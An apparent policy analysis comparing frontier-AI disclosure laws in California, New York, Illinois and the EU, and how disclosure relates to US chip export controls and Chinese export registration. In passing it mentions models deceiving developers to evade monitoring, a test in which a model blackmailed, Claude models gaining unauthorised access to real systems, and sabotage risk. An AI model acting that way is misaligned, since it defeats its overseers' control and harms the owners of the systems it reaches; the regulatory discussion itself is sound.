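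The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad, or when a foreign owner takes control of it. The last case resembles Meta's agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing forced the companies to reverse that deal. ChinaTalk interprets registration as a way to collect data before deciding what to license.

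The ministries took public comments for a month, until mid-November, and the licence requirements do not take effect until the ministries issue the final catalogue. In the meantime, the exemption gives Chinese developers a reason to publish models before the rules are final, because models that are already public stay exempt.

If Beijing does decide to license open model releases, it will control something that American law does not restrict and that American chip controls and disclosure rules cannot regulate. Chinese companies would lose some of the foreign users they gained through openness. American officials who worry about Chinese open models helping terrorists might welcome licensing. But Beijing appears to want mainly to protect intellectual property and state security, so its licensing office could approve a model that answers questions about biological weapons and hold back one that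 reveals a valuable training method.

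## What must frontier developers disclose?

Export law allows American developers to publish their safety reports, and a growing number of states require them to. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer. The New York and Illinois laws start to apply in January 2027. The European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025.

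The three state laws share most of their wording, partly because New York rewrote its act to match California's more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models nationwide.

### Who has to comply

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold. Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. Most of the duties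 fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

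Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4 above both thresholds and GPT-5 above only the European one. The largest Chinese training run in Epoch AI's data also exceeds only the European threshold. Therefore, of the four sets of rules, only the EU's is likely to apply to a leading Chinese developer, and only if that developer offers its model in Europe.

California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that its threshold might miss some dangerous models. Models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, according to the findings. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions, but it can't change them itself.

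Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing can train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and still not be a "large" developer. It must produce a short report on each model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers.

### The rules side by side

The European column combines the binding AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

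| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵; lighter duties below |
| Revenue test for main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Published | Safety framework, transparency report | Safety framework, transparency report | Safety framework, transparency report, redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed |
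| Sent to an authority | Internal-use risk summaries, incidents | Internal-use risk summaries, incidents, ownership statement | Internal-use risk summaries, incidents, ownership statement | Full framework and model report, incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
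| Independent checks | No audit | No audit | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Through the general EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

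### One model under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans a model that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Training starts in February, the company's own engineers begin using the model in June, and customers get access in September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the company must disclose these documents.

1. *A safety framework, on its website by the time training starts.* The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using the model internally. The company has to follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
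2. *Confidential summaries of internal risks, from June.* Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of the model.
3. *A transparency report, no later than the release in September.* Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card that contains all this is enough.
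4. *Incident reports, if something goes wrong.* The company has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
5. *A new transparency report for each substantially modified version.* The company's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial.

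The company may black out sensitive passages, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't need anyone's approval at any point. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it doesn't require any agency to review frameworks or transparency reports before a release.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, a criminal who directs a model step by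 step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack falls outside the definition. Yet concern about human hackers using a capable model apparently prompted the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

The definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap, because it covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to California. New York and Illinois adopted the same wording. The European Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives the developer five days to report it.

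Under SB 53, developers must also report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The blackmail result that opens Amodei's 2025 essay came from a test, so SB 53 would not have required an incident report about it.

### Where the other laws go further

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners before developing or running a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of the office that administers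 the act. That office is within the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator, which can write further rules. California gave its emergency office no comparable general power.

Illinois also requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable requirement in the other two states. The requirement begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

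The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an outside auditor each year with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

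Such an audit tests whether a developer complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, not whether a model is safe. If a developer's framework sets a high threshold for danger and the developer faithfully applies it, the auditor should find that it complied. The audit still fills a large gap, because the California and New York laws do not require an independent person to compare what a developer wrote with what it did.

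An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech argued that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers still delayed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028, and they clarified the auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

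The EU relies less on publication. A developer that signs the Code sends its full framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act itself requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. The state laws cover much of this by requiring developers to describe and follow their own methods, but they set no minimum standard.

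The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not give any official this power.

### Disclosure in practice

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law lets the state enforce these frameworks, which had been voluntary.

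In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. This is sensible legal drafting, but it shows how a company can limit its exposure by putting only the promises it is sure to keep in the binding document and leaving more ambitious ones out.

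The first prominent allegation of a breach came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for hacking, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against any such model undermining its developer. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

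SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to fail to follow its own framework, so what would have been an argument about a broken promise became a legal question about the meaning of one sentence in a company policy. But only the attorney general can take it to court, and a company that makes a reasonable statement in good faith has a defence against the charge of misleading the public. The episode also gives other developers a reason to write vaguely, since nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment with no definite content.

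Official evidence on compliance is scarce because the first state reports are not due until 2027. California's emergency office must publish its first summary of incidents that year, and its summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. During 2026, outsiders could judge the quality of what developers published but had no official count of the incidents developers reported privately.

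The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, provides a baseline for what companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a model is built, the model itself and its use after release. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40, down from 58 in the second, from May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and their models' effects after release.

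Those scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law works. The fall from 58 to 40 also overstates any decline, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Complying with all three state laws would raise a company's score only a little, because they don't require developers to disclose training data or compute. IBM's result shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list, though IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect than OpenAI does.

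### Disclosure as a security measure

Disclosure can improve security by showing which risks a developer has neglected. A developer that has never considered what happens if its own engineers rely on a deceptive model must now write something about that risk, and readers can compare its answer with its rivals'. Other developers can copy a good method, and researchers and insurers can press a company that gives too little detail.

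A disclosure law can hold a company to its commitments only if someone can find out when the company breaks them. The California attorney general cannot observe a developer's internal work, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

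The financial deterrent is weak. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the larger company $600 million. The state laws allow a penalty for each violation, so repeated breaches would cost more, and a public lawsuit could hurt a company that sells to banks and hospitals. But the penalty alone would not make a developer delay a release if it expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing early.

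Disclosure does not stop a dangerous release. A developer may publish its transparency report at the same time as the model. If the report accurately stated that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company's framework allowed release anyway, the release would comply with SB 53, though the company might face lawsuits under other laws if someone were hurt. Early publicity might lead the company to withdraw a hosted model, but nobody could recall weights the company had already released.

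### Amodei's case for going further

Anthropic backed all three state laws, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had concluded that they were no longer enough. In an essay on AI policy published that month, he presents transparency as the right response to uncertainty about AI's risks. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could foresee that models might help make biological weapons or act dangerously on their own, but it could not tell what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed safety law written then would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would let the public and scientists watch the risks develop, and lawmakers could later use the evidence to write precise rules.

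He argues that this later moment has come. His main evidence is Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill he thinks showed that AI models now matter to national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon and serious risks from autonomous models not long after. Legislation can take years, while models change within months, and he worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind. He still wants rules only for the dangers emerging now, along with groundwork for responding faster to later ones.

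Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a public agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to meet security standards for their model weights and report incidents promptly. To prevent political abuse, he would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

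The argument for a testing law addresses the main weakness of disclosure. It is strongest for open-weight models, because only a test before release can still prevent harm. Such a law would also have helped in June, when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing a standard or its evidence. Both sides would have known what the government had to show.

His account of the evidence is less convincing. Disclosure was supposed to supply the facts for a later law, but when he wrote, SB 53 had been in force for only five months and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Anthropic made the discovery about Mythos through its own testing, not from reports to a state office. His case rests on what the models can do, so it would be just as strong if no state had passed a disclosure law.

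### What opponents of mandatory testing say

For the companies above these thresholds, paperwork costs little compared with training. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 70 million H100-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is $140 million before salaries, failed experiments and data. Employing a few people to write and check reports adds little to that. Testing that can block a release costs more because it takes time. If an approval takes eight weeks and competitors release better models every few months, the developer loses much of the period in which its model could have led the market. It loses this time even if the tester finds nothing wrong, whereas a disclosure law does not make it wait for approval.

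Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people struggle to predict a technology's effects until it is hard to control. Both problems apply to his own proposal. If Congress wrote particular tests into law, developers could train their models to pass them, and models would soon have new abilities that the tests didn't cover. Congress could avoid this by naming only the four dangers and letting testers choose their methods. But someone would then have to decide what "unacceptable" means, and the more freedom officials have, the more room they have for the favouritism he wants to rule out.

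Aviation regulators base their standards on decades of crash investigations. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, or an agreed figure for how much help with a weapon is too much. For example, Fable 5 was tested at length before its launch, but Anthropic and the government disagreed within days about how serious a jailbreak was. More testing would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about how much risk to accept.

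The charge that Anthropic wants rules to protect its own position is stronger against testing rules than disclosure rules. Any company can publish a report on its own schedule, but a company that needs a tester's approval has to wait until a tester is available. If few organisations can do the work, a newcomer may wait behind established developers that already know the testers and their methods. The compute threshold protects small start-ups from this delay, but not a company that is just becoming large enough to challenge the leaders.

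Private testers would ease the shortage, but they would have a conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies collected fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and many gave risky securities top ratings. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but it lets the developer choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A government that licensed private testers could assign them to developers and collect the fees itself, but it would need a larger agency.

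Some opponents of mandatory testing support disclosure. Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, for example, supported a national transparency rule. Officials enforcing a disclosure law only have to judge whether a company told the truth and followed its own rules, while those enforcing a testing law have to judge whether a new technology is safe enough to sell. If they misjudge its safety, they can block a useful model or approve a dangerous one.

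## How could disclosure support chip controls?

Officials who enforce chip controls need to know where the chips are, who uses them and how dangerous a given amount of computing power would be if a rival had it. A developer's safety report may help them assess the danger, but on its own it provides little information about where chips go.

Chip controls also target companies beyond the reach of American disclosure laws, including smugglers in China that have no safety frameworks to publish. Disclosure can therefore support the controls mostly indirectly, by revealing what American companies know about their own security, computing and customers.

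### How developers protect their weights

A stolen model undercuts the chip controls, so BIS has a direct interest in how well developers guard their weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework covering their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, including protection against their own staff. Licensing officers can read these frameworks because they are public.

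BIS could use an American developer's disclosures when a company applies to ship chips to a data centre abroad where the developer plans to run its models. It could compare the developer's stated standards with the security at the site and write any missing protections into the licence. BIS removed its general control on model weights in November 2026, so conditions on chip licences are one of its few remaining ways to require such protections.

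However, the details most useful to BIS would be who can copy the weights, how fast a connection could transfer them out, and how the company vets its staff. A careful company would redact all of these, and SB 53 does not require it to send BIS the unredacted text.

### Thefts and other serious incidents

If someone stole a model, a prompt report would let BIS restrict the chips the thief needs to run it. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits on three eight-chip H200 servers, so a company with 10,000 H200s could run about 400 copies. After a theft, BIS could hold back pending licences for chips with fast memory. The November 2026 rule also lets BIS require a licence for particular items by telling the seller that they pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data centre, according to National Law Review.

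SB 53 would rarely produce such a report, because it does not cover thefts in which nobody is hurt. The European Code of Practice covers them, but developers report them to the European Commission, not to BIS.

Even a reportable theft might not come to BIS's attention. The developer files a form with California's Office of Emergency Services giving the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. BIS would also want to know the model's size and where the copy went. California may pass the report to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but it does not have to. BIS could not get the report through a public-records request because these reports are exempt, and the state's annual summary contains only anonymised totals (Mayer Brown, 2025). A legislature could fix most of this by making the theft of weights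 reportable in itself and requiring that BIS receive a confidential copy of the report.

Reports of other incidents could help officials judge what current models can do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Written reports of such incidents, using common definitions, would have been a better basis for the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it received. But SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report these three incidents unless they had hurt someone, caused catastrophic damage or involved a model deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls.

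### The reports BIS proposed in 2024

BIS once planned to collect much of this information itself. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing large models and owners of large computing clusters. BIS sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed making the reports a regular requirement.

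The proposal, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024), covered US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
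- acquiring, building or coming to possess a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold is about 101,000 H100 chips at their dense 16-bit speed. At 40% of that speed, those chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

After each notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

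1. training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done about them;
4. anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

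BIS wanted the results of model tests covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that stopped its reportable activities would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The public would not have seen the answers, because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

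The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS reasoned that arms makers would need to build large AI models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models and whether they were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries' use of these models. BIS did not present developers' reports as a tool for licensing chips or explain whether its licensing staff could use them. The legal argument was also open to challenge, since a permanent duty to report safety tests every quarter goes well beyond an occasional study of an industry.

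In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. The objection is reasonable if the thresholds are meant to measure danger, because a more capable model can take less computing to train, as GPT-5 apparently did compared with Grok 4. But computing is a sensible measure for officials who license chips, because chips supply it.

BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order two months later, and the reports never became a regular requirement. The revocation ended the instruction to collect them, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that gave BIS the power to run surveys under that Act. A later administration could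 therefore try again to require the reports, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force.

### What officials could learn from training and cluster reports

Suppose a company reports a cluster of 100,000 H100s and one training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. The run needs only about a third of the chips, so BIS could ask who is using the rest. If the company instead reported a run too large for its own cluster, BIS could ask where else the run took place.

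Such questions would be most useful for data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent chips without a BIS licence. A cluster report alone would not name the tenants, but BIS could have asked about them under its fourth heading. The 2023 order also sought identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

No state law provides an equivalent. A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 reveals that it has started, or intends to start, a training run above 10²⁶ operations. It does not have to disclose how far the run exceeds that threshold or what clusters it owns. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission doesn't license exports of American chips.

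Officials would also have to decide how far to trust the figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that American and European rules have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical check. He considers cloud companies' billing records the most readily available check, because they already show which chips a customer used and for how long. These records don't cover developers who use their own data centres or customers who split a run among several providers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

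The 2024 proposal would not have exposed most smuggling. Megaspeed, which is suspected of importing more chips than its data centres hold, is Singaporean and would not have had to report clusters it ran abroad. A dealer who keeps chips in a warehouse before selling them to China has no cluster to report.

### Why the thresholds don't match

Developer laws and BIS's November 2026 data-centre rule both use computing to decide whom they cover, but they measure it differently. The BIS rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which accounts for the bit length of the numbers a chip processes, while developer laws count the operations in a whole training run, regardless of bit length.

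At 16 bits, the data-centre threshold of 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or about 758 H100s. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), they supply

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that rate, a tenant would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the state laws begin.

The answer changes if a developer uses 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for most of the arithmetic in training V3. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, but its TPP stays the same. If the same 758 chips still achieved 40% of their rated speed, they would supply 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and reach 10²⁶ in a little over five years.

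The table shows how many H100s correspond to each threshold. For the two thresholds based on a whole training run, the number is calculated for chips running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS data-centre rule, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 | 758 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | about 3,250 | about 1,625 |
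| State laws, and training runs in BIS's 2024 proposal | 10²⁶ operations | about 32,500 | about 16,250 |
| Clusters in BIS's 2024 proposal | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 101,000 | about 50,500 |

The data-centre rule thus applies to customers far too small for the state developer laws, even if they train in 8-bit precision. A company that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model from scratch would be well below every developer threshold in the table, wherever it was based. Developers' reports would not help BIS find such a customer, so BIS has to rely on customer checks by sellers and data centres.

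The small tenants still matter. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A tenant just under BIS's line could in principle do the same amount of computing in about 80 days using 8-bit numbers. To train a comparable model, it would also need data, skilled staff and computing for experiments. A tenant can instead use the chips to run a finished model, which doesn't count towards any training threshold. H200s totalling 12 million TPP, with the same TPP per chip as H100s, could run about 30 copies of Kimi K3.

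Legislators could lower the developer threshold to match BIS's, but they would then be regulating many companies that are far from the frontier. BIS would get more useful information from a short list of large customers supplied by each cloud company, since a customer's size and owner matter more to chip controls than its safety policy.

### Mass copying of a model's answers

Developers can sometimes see rivals collecting their models' answers for distillation, which BIS cannot directly observe. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers in February 2026 came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of under 700 each. A busy ordinary customer might use a model that much, so a developer has to link the accounts to detect the copying, for example through payment details, network addresses or similar requests.

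If the developer gave BIS those details, officials could look for the same front companies among the customers of foreign data centres. They could also warn chip sellers about those companies, or consider the conduct when a laboratory's supplier applied for a licence. Learning how much of a rival's progress might come from copying would also help BIS judge whether the chip controls were working.

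SB 53 does not require developers to report customers who question a model through false accounts, because those customers take no weights and usually injure nobody. Anthropic published its figures voluntarily, but another developer might withhold similar findings to avoid embarrassment.

A reporting duty would need a careful definition, since a legitimate company testing a product can also send millions of requests. Because the developer making the accusation competes with the laboratory it accuses, BIS would need to see the underlying evidence and let the accused company respond before it refused anyone chips. The benefit might be modest, because the three laboratories Anthropic named are Chinese and their suppliers already need licences to send them advanced chips. The reports would help most with intermediaries that hide their Chinese owners.

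### What employees know

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters find only about a quarter of chip smuggling. Many people who see the rest probably work for server makers, distributors and data-centre operators. SB 53 protects them only if they work on critical-incident risks at a frontier developer.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, certain people inside the company or "a federal authority", which would include BIS. But SB 53 doesn't protect a sales manager who discovers that a customer is a front for a Chinese company and reports the export violation. The manager would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell the government about violations of state or federal law.

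SB 53 could still expose an export violation indirectly. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep its weights on guarded servers in the United States, but a manager copies them to a Malaysian data centre that also rents chips to a Chinese company without the necessary licence. The copying would violate SB 53, which requires the developer to follow its framework. A covered employee could therefore report it with legal protection, and California could pass the report to the federal government, where BIS might discover the unlicensed rental. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning in its July 2025 proposal, which would make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework so that existing whistleblower laws would apply.

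Protecting employees who report violations would also encourage companies to report their own past violations, which BIS has asked them to do, according to WilmerHale. A company has more reason to come forward if it knows that its staff can safely report it first. For chip controls to benefit fully, lawmakers would need to protect people throughout the supply chain, not only those at model developers.

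### Reports that follow the chips

The November 2026 rule does require disclosure of where some chips go, but the duty falls on the companies that ship them. They must file monthly reports on chips for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and the four other new licence countries. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

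BIS could add up the shipments to each site and ask questions if the total exceeded what the building could hold. The reports cover only American-owned recipients, which BIS apparently considers less risky, but BIS already gets some information about other buyers in these countries from licence applications. Neither source shows whether the chips are still at the site a year later.

Malaysia may soon supply some of the missing information. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so if 1,000 chips left a data centre, its demand could fall by about 1.25 megawatts. A drop that size would be obvious at a small site but easy to miss at one that uses 100 megawatts. Power figures would be even less help in finding a tenant near BIS's threshold,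 because 758 H100s fill only 95 servers and draw less than one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made disclosure a condition of getting chips. Under its broadest approval, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could build data centres in most of the world without further licences. They had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in those countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). To show that it met this requirement, a company had to know where its chips were. If this rule and the 2024 reporting proposal had both taken effect, an American developer with approved data centres abroad would have reported to BIS on both its chips and the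 security of its model weights.

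## Does disclosure help rivals?

A report that helps American officials judge a model might also help a Chinese competitor build one. Chip controls withhold computing power, so a competitor gains most from information that lets it do more with the chips it has, or that helps it steal a finished model. The state laws require very little public disclosure of either kind of information.

### What a competitor could use

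| Information | What a competitor could do with it | Value to a competitor | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Copy the developer's tests and decision rules | Low | Publication |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | See how far ahead a model is | Low if the model is on sale, higher if not | Published summaries |
| Security measures | Plan a theft of model weights | Low in outline, high in detail | A published outline |
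| Training compute | Judge whether a larger training run pays off | Moderate | Nothing beyond the fact that a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations |
| Architecture and training methods | Train a better model on the same chips | High | Nothing |
| Details of incidents | Exploit a weak safeguard | High until the developer repairs it | A short confidential report |

If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given score, a competitor that copies it gains as much in training as it would by doubling its chips. A figure for training compute is less useful, because the competitor would still have to get the chips. Test results for a model on sale add little, since anyone can pay for access and run tests. They are more useful to a competitor when the developer tested the model with its safeguards off or has not released it.

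Trade-secret law covers more than methods and weights. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that a secret can also be the knowledge that something does not work, or the fact that a company is pursuing a certain ability. Knowing which ideas failed would be valuable to a laboratory short of chips, because it could skip those experiments.

### What recent documents reveal

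Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is about 100 pages long. It rates the risk that the company's models will sabotage the organisations using them as "very low but not negligible", and it describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its coding tool. The appendix on protecting model weights is about two pages long, and Anthropic redacted the whole of the preceding appendix, including its title. No section covers architecture or training compute.

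System cards sometimes contain hints about training. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's hacking skill probably came from its general abilities rather than targeted training. A competitor could conclude that a good general model will gain some hacking skill without special training, but would not learn how to build the general model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which a competitor could have found out by paying to use both models.

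For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named Amazon and Google as its cloud suppliers and listed three programming tools that anyone can download. It described the training data only as a mix of public, private and machine-generated material. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also omits the model's architecture and parameter count.

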